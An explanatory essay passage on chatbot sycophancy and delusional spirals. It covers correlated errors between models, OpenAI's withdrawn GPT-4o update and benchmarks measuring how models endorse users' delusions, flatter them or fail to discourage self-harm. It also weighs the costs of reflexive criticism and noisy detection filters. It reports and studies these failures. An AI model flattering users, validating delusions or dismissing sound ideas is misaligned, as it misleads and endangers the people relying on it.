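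Some indirect evidence supports asking a chatbot for the strongest objection to an idea. In the number puzzle, people who saw examples that contradicted their guesses became less confident, and in Rathje and colleagues' study, a chatbot that challenged people's political views made their attitudes slightly less extreme. But a chatbot will produce an objection to almost any idea on request, just as it will produce praise, so the fact that it found one is no evidence that the idea is wrong. The content of the objection can still be useful. If the chatbot points out that keener pupils may choose the window seats, the teacher has something she can check in her mark book.

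The user may also treat the objection as a test that the idea has passed. After reading three objections and the chatbot's answer to each, she could feel that the theory had survived criticism, even though the criticism and the defence came from the same conversation.

### Consulting a second model

*The Decision to Verify* found that people who tended to get second opinions from other AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results, were more accurate than those who did not. The researchers suggest consulting other AI tools as a way to avoid overreliance. Their own analysis makes this doubtful, because the same person was no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than usual. Perhaps people who consult several AI tools are better at finding answers.

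People who visited more AI sources were significantly more likely to give the right answer when the original chatbot was right, but there was no significant difference when it was wrong. The additional sources may therefore have helped people accept correct answers more than reject wrong ones, although the researchers recorded only which tools people opened, not the answers they got.

One of the questions, about which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror, shows how two models can share an error. The researchers' answer is bottlenose dolphins, from a 2001 study, but a 2006 study of Asian elephants became more famous, and many web pages call the elephants the first. Two chatbots from different companies can both answer "elephants" because they found those pages in a web search, without either checking the claim.

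Suppose two models are each wrong on 10 of 100 questions. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only about one question and both right on about 81. Even if they give the same wrong answer to that one question, an answer they agree on has only about a 1.2% chance of being false. But if the second model repeats six of the first model's ten errors, they will agree on six wrong answers and 86 right ones, so an agreed answer has about a 6.5% chance of being false. That is only about a third lower than the 10% chance of error with one model alone.

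When a user pastes the first chatbot's reply into the second, the second tends to reuse any faulty argument in it, even when told to check it. The user can avoid this by asking the second chatbot the original question in neutral words. Disagreement between the two is often more useful than agreement, because the user then knows that at least one is wrong and that she needs another source.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

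Developers can improve or worsen every conversation at once by changing the model. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, then withdrew it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes the company's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI said that besides flattering people, the update had been "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

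Feedback on a single reply can't easily reveal this kind of harm. A user may like one reply after another that calls an idea brilliant, and discover only weeks later that the idea was worthless. By then, those replies have already counted as successes in training.

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to change how it handles such conversations. OpenAI compared the old and new versions using new tests of how they respond to unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and to signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. It built these tests from cases its existing models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

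### Testing models in long conversations

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) points out that each reply in a conversation can seem harmless even when the whole conversation shows someone deteriorating. A test that sends a model only isolated messages would miss this. Spiral-Bench, created by the researcher Sam Paech, was one of the first public tests to use long conversations instead. According to The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking*, it runs 30 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model, Kimi K2, plays a trusting "seeker". GPT-5 then grades each reply for behaviors such as pushing back, flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion. In the summer of 2025, GPT-5 pushed back more than GPT-4o and flattered much less.

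In the audit *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, research assistants used 14 of Spiral-Bench's opening prompts and copied the messages into the ChatGPT website. Most benchmarks use the API, which lets programs send messages to a model directly. On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much negative behavior per turn as GPT-5. But GPT-4o's score was nearly twice as high through the API as on the website, so an automated test can misrepresent the product people use.

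GPT-5 still had an average sycophancy score of nearly 1 per turn. The audit describes this as nearly one sycophantic behavior per reply, but the score also reflects how strong each behavior was, on a scale from 1 to 3. A mild compliment in every reply would produce the same average as extreme flattery in every third reply. The assistants also agreed only moderately when rating individual behaviors.

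Simulated users can expose odd failures too. In one conversation, GPT-5 persuaded the simulated user to call a crisis line. The user kept chatting, reporting that they were in an ambulance and later at the hospital. GPT-5 replied approvingly without questioning this unlikely story, and its replies still counted as good behavior.

Results can also go out of date quickly. In August 2025, GPT-5 showed about ten times as much negative as positive behavior through the API, and by early October the proportions had reversed. The audit presents this as a warning about unexplained changes to models. But the October tests took place around the time of OpenAI's update, so the reversal may mean that the new training worked.

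#### Results from 2026

Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, replaced the simulated user with real ones. They took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the chat logs of 18 of the 19 harmed users in the earlier study, and had a range of older and newer models write the next reply at each point. Another model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 behaviors. These are the rates for the group of behaviors that includes endorsing a delusion:

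| Source of the replies | Rate |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 86.2% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% |

The first row is a poor baseline. Moore and colleagues chose the excerpts because the original replies showed these behaviors, so almost any new reply would look better. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet the rate fell from 86.2% to 50.3% when it generated new ones. Comparing those new replies with GPT-5.4's is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

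Newer and larger models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote as if it had a personal relationship with the user more often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27.0% against 13.6%). A model that seldom encourages delusions can still handle these conversations poorly. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5.0% of the relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4.

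Longer conversations weakened the safeguards. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in users with suicidal thoughts 30.0% of the time, and 41.1% of the time when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. Twenty-message tests may therefore make models look safer than they are after weeks of conversation. However, the method makes a model continue from another chatbot's replies, and a model that had challenged the delusion at the start might never have reached that point.

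In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina and colleagues simulated 4,200 conversations of 16 turns each and let them develop freely. The simulated users were invented people based on 40 reported cases. Each person appeared in two versions with the same level of distress, one with a delusion and one without. In the delusional version, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53% to 61%. In the version without a delusion, every model's rate was below 6%.

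The smaller models generally recognised distress when the researchers asked them to assess it, but often failed to act on it. In the final, most dangerous phase, OLMo-3-7B suggested help in 37.2% of turns when the user had no delusion and 8.3% when the user had one. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that each premise a model accepts makes it harder for the model to object later, an effect they call "narrative debt". Longer runs of acceptance were associated with fewer suggestions of help, but this could also be because the weaker models both accept premises for longer and suggest help less often.

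The researchers then tried several instructions on the four open models. The models confirmed delusions less when asked to decide whether the user held a delusion and then write guidance for their own reply. Asking them to assess the user's distress first did not have this effect. The researchers suggest training models on examples that comfort the person without endorsing the belief, though they haven't tested this.

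In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when the danger came from the broader context, and refused fewer harmless ones. These results concern harmful requests more than agreement with a false theory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests, also cautions that observing no failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

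### When the doubt is wrong

A chatbot that rejected every idea would never cause a spiral of praise, but its opinions would be as worthless as a flatterer's because it would respond to sound and unsound ideas in the same way. Suppose people bring it 100 ideas, of which 20 are sound. Anyone who trusts its criticism will abandon all 20 sound ideas along with the rest. Now suppose another chatbot endorses 16 of the 20 sound ideas and 16 of the 80 unsound ones, and criticises the others. Its endorsement raises the chance that an idea is sound from 20% to 50%, and its criticism lowers the chance to about 6%. Its opinions are useful because it endorses a larger share of the sound ideas than of the unsound ones, and making a chatbot more critical overall doesn't ensure this.

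Debu Sinha's *SycoBench-600* tests whether a model gives in to a wrong suggestion and whether it accepts a correct one. A model that always kept its first answer would do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

A model can wrongly challenge a user's claim because its information is out of date. *The Decision to Verify* asked which country has the most forest per person. The correct answer was Suriname during the experiment, but Guyana overtook it soon afterwards. A chatbot that relied on older pages would now "correct" a user who said Guyana, and it would be a mistake to praise it for resisting pressure. A model can also wrongly challenge a new idea if its sources contain nothing that supports it.

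Too much doubt also causes errors. In the same experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones. Overall they were slightly less accurate, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. The same suspicion would probably have reduced their accuracy more if the chatbot had usually been right.

A reply that expresses doubt can feel dismissive to someone in distress. In *Lost in Delusion*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was about as unlikely as GPT-5.5 to confirm a delusion, but it scored higher for dismissing the user's emotions (0.71 against 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2). Human raters often disagreed about what counted as dismissive, so the difference is uncertain. Someone who feels dismissed may switch to a more agreeable chatbot. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* cites press reports that users complained GPT-5 was colder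 than GPT-4o, the model it replaced, and that OpenAI brought GPT-4o back.

Automatic detection can raise false alarms and miss real delusions. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that Moore and colleagues propose filters to flag potentially harmful conversations, though they acknowledge that this could raise privacy concerns. When Aquilina and colleagues had models look for delusions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages from distressed users who had none, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the real ones. If delusions are rare, even a much better filter's flags would often be wrong. For example, if one conversation in 1,000 involves a delusion, and a filter catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, only about one in 12 flagged conversations will involve a delusion.

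The other 11 users might include a novelist, a physicist with an unusual theory and someone describing a real case of harassment. A chatbot would do harm by telling each of them to seek psychiatric help, but asking what evidence would change their mind would be only a small inconvenience. The teacher's chatbot could have responded to her first message by suggesting that she compare the marks with the seating plan, without having to decide whether her idea was right.
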